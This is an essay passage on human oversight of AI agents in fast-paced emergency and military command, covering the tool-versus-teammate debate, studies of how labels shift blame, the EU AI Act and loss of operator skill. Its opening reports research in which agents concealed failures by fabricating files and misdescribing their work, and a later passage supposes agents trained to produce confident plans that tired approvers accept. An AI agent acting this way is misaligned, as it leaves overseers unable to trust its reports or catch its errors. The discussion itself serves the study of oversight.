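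Newer agents make this harder because some give misleading accounts of their work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions, which is practical after an emergency but rarely during one.

### Tool or teammate

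Researchers disagree about whether to call such an agent a teammate. A journal published a set of essays on the question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

Gary Klein, whose interviews with fire officers led to the RPD model, favors treating agents as teammates. He and his co-authors start from how people work together. Team members agree, often without saying so, to pursue a common goal and to warn the others if they have to drop out. They also act predictably, accept direction from one another and keep their shared knowledge up to date. In one army exercise, a brigade commander telephoned a staff officer to make sure the officer had seen an important event on the shared display, because the display did not show who had noticed it.

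Klein, Woods and colleagues turn these habits into ten requirements for a machine:

- commit to the team's goals, and signal when it can't do its part
- model what its teammates intend and whether they are in difficulty
- be predictable
- accept direction
- make its status and intentions obvious
- interpret its teammates' signals
- negotiate goals when the situation changes
- treat plans as open to revision by the team
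- help direct attention to what matters
- keep down the time and effort that coordination costs

Some of these requirements conflict. An agent that keeps adapting to its operator becomes less predictable, so the operator may be reluctant to adapt to it. R-CAST met several of them, since its partner could see which stage of the decision the agent had reached and could override it. But it gave no warning that its ticked boxes depended on old reports.

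The best argument for this approach is that operators have to plan around what an agent does, whatever it is called. Johnson and Vera (2019) add that machines do not become simpler to use as they become more capable, and that a machine without teamwork skills can require more people and more training. Some evidence comes from the simulated drone crews, whose software teammate could communicate in simple language but did not anticipate what the others needed to know. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the people then adapted to its behaviour, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

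In 2004, Klein and his co-authors conceded that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make. They thought an agent might one day take part like a young child or a novice, taking language literally. Language models have overcome much of that limitation, but an agent that writes fluently can still fail to report that its data are old.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants powerful tools under human control. In a book extract, *Hitting the Books*, he objects to calling computers teammates because they are very different from human ones, and proposes the word "tele-bots" for devices that people control. His strongest argument is that a computer is never liable or accountable in any legal system, so a word like "teammate", which suggests shared responsibility, can mislead the people who are fully responsible.

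As evidence, Shneiderman cites products such as cameras, which set the focus and exposure but let the photographer change them. He also cites the Boeing 737 MAX, blaming excessive automation for two crashes that killed 346 people. The crashes also support the other side, because before the first one the pilots' manual did not explain the software that pushed the nose down, so the crew had little chance of predicting what it would do. Shneiderman also accepts that people can have too much control. A car that refused to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit would save many lives, although it would delay a parent taking an injured child to hospital.

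Both sides therefore want a machine that people can understand, predict and redirect. But Klein and his co-authors want the agent to take on some of the duties of a team member, while Shneiderman leaves all of those duties with the people who build and use the agent.

The National Academies committee accepts the word "teammate" in a narrow sense, for an AI system that has a role in a team and works interdependently with the other members. In its view, this does not make the system human-like or equal to people, or take control away from them. The committee compares such teams to people working with animals, and considers it misleading to give an AI human-like features. The comparison is useful because a search dog has a role in a rescue team, but its handler answers for what it does. These are the committee's judgments, and it lists as a research gap whether what we know about human or human-animal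 teams applies to teams with AI at all.

### What the label changes

The committee's definition will not help much if people understand the word differently. Wiles and colleagues tested this on 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Each manager checked five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee, although the documents were the same in every case.

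The label had no significant effect on average, but it did affect the 23 percent of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. When these managers thought an AI employee had written the documents, they caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than when they thought a tool had, a relative drop of 16 percent. They assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They also asked for further review 22 points more often.

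The published figures imply that these managers caught about 44 percent of the errors with the tool label and 37 percent with the employee label, and asked for further review in about 50 and 72 percent of cases, respectively. If each review went to a second person who was as good as the first and missed errors independently, the share of errors caught would be nearly equal, at 56 percent with the tool label and 54 percent with the employee label. Offices can usually make time for a second review, but an operator with only a few seconds to act usually can't.

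The result comes from a subgroup of about 290 people divided among three labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Organisations with agents on their charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and either difference could explain why only their managers responded.

Seeing an AI as a teammate affects people's acceptance of it differently from hearing someone else call it one. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), a survey of 751 employees found that those who saw their AI as a teammate were more willing to accept it. In the accompanying experiments, presenting an AI as a teammate led people to credit it with more of a mind, which was associated with higher acceptance. Once the researchers accounted for this, the label itself lowered some measures of acceptance. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues assigned 217 people to imagine working with either an AI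 tool or an AI teammate, and also found that people's own view of the AI need not match its assigned role.

An agent's rank and appearance may also affect how much people trust and blame it. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played a simple air-traffic control game with artificial teammates of different military ranks. Trust meant accepting the agent's recommendations, so a designer could raise acceptance by giving an agent a face and a junior rank, without improving its advice.

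Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) said they had delayed or avoided using capable systems when they could not establish who would be accountable for them. They found the idea of an AI teammate more useful in brainstorming, where people review the results before relying on them. In *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Lim (2025) argues that AI teammates are inevitable but tells leaders to establish clear accountability for them.

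### Answering for a decision made in seconds

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,801 people descriptions of a harmful mistake in handling bank loans. Either two people or a person and an AI had made the mistake together, and nothing showed which of them was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the person 7 to 14 points more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined being that person. This was apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently.

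This result and the finding that managers shifted accountability to an AI employee can both be true, because Wiles and colleagues compared two labels for an AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human partner. A person can get more of the blame when working with an AI than with a human colleague, and still get less as the AI takes on a larger role.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes a study in which about 300 people read about a legal decision where an AI played a small, moderate or large part. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with the least AI involvement to 3.87 with the most, while ratings of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The descriptions stated how much authority the human had, so participants' ratings partly repeat what they had just read.

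These were imagined cases with no time limit. In the command-post experiment, officers with agents gave an order about every 18 seconds on average, while also watching the map. Suppose such an officer accepts the agent's ticked boxes in four seconds, and the operation endangers a school that the agent missed because its report was 12 seconds old. The officer gave the order, but a developer let the agent ignore the age of its data, someone failed to warn the officers about this, and a commander put one person in charge of twelve targets. If an inquiry blames only the officer, the next officer will face the same conditions.

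An inquiry could divide responsibility more fairly if the system recorded what was on the screen, what the agent held back, and how long the officer had before the action took effect. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing every agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. That is fair only if the person has the power to change or stop the agent. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody who benefits from approving an agent's output should oversee that agent, and that organisations should remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

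The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people in charge must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse what it does. High-risk systems include those that prioritise emergency calls or triage patients, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A 2023 US Defense Department directive required weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it set no minimum time for that judgment.

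Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether an overseer can realistically do all this at every decision point. An officer who gives an order every 18 seconds may have a working override button but be unable to interpret much of what the agent displays.

One way to test whether operators with an override button actually catch the agent's errors is to plant known errors in its output during exercises, at the normal working pace, and count how many they catch. A precise estimate takes a fair number of planted errors. If operators catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

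### Losing the practice behind recognition

An overseer also needs enough skill to recognise when the agent is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them makes people worse at overseeing.

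People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for and weigh evidence, and people who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. Developers may then train agents on those approvals, which could teach the agents to produce confident, simple plans that tired people accept.

Their paper is an argument and contains no new measurements. It presents the training loop only as a possibility. It cites research on reduced critical thinking and vigilance, software developers' accounts of struggling to stay attentive, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain areas. The essay result is far from showing that a fire officer would fail to notice a room that is too hot and too quiet. Tiredness during a shift and loss of skill over years need separate evidence, because a break can cure only the tiredness.

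The RPD model gives a more specific reason to expect a loss. The officer whose crew escaped before the floor collapsed sensed something was wrong because he knew how ordinary fires behave. An officer who attends only the unusual fires has less to compare them with.

Suppose an officer commands 100 incidents a year, and an agent takes over the 90 routine ones. The officer would then need ten years to command as many incidents as they used to in one. If officers kept a fifth of the routine incidents, they would command 28 a year. Officers with 20 years' experience might not lose much skill at first, but new recruits would never gain as much experience. A trial with today's experts could therefore show that people oversee an agent well, even though the next generation might not.

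People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it does not show how much skill people will lose.

An agent could also help people practise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that operators record their own view before they see the agent's, and regularly do the task without it. An officer who writes down "basement fire" before seeing the agent's reading, and later learns where the fire began, gets the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. This would take time at urgent incidents, so a fire service might do it at minor ones and use simulators to practise for urgent ones. Some organisations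 might want to track whether operators are approving requests faster and faster. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance.

Few studies follow teams long enough to measure a loss of skill. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that long-term team development was among the least explored subjects. In the command-post experiment, each team worked for only 90 minutes in total. Researchers could measure the loss directly by following officers who use an agent and similar officers who do not over several years, and testing both groups without the agent at the start and the end. The study would need to include new recruits, who have the most to learn from the cases the agent takes over.
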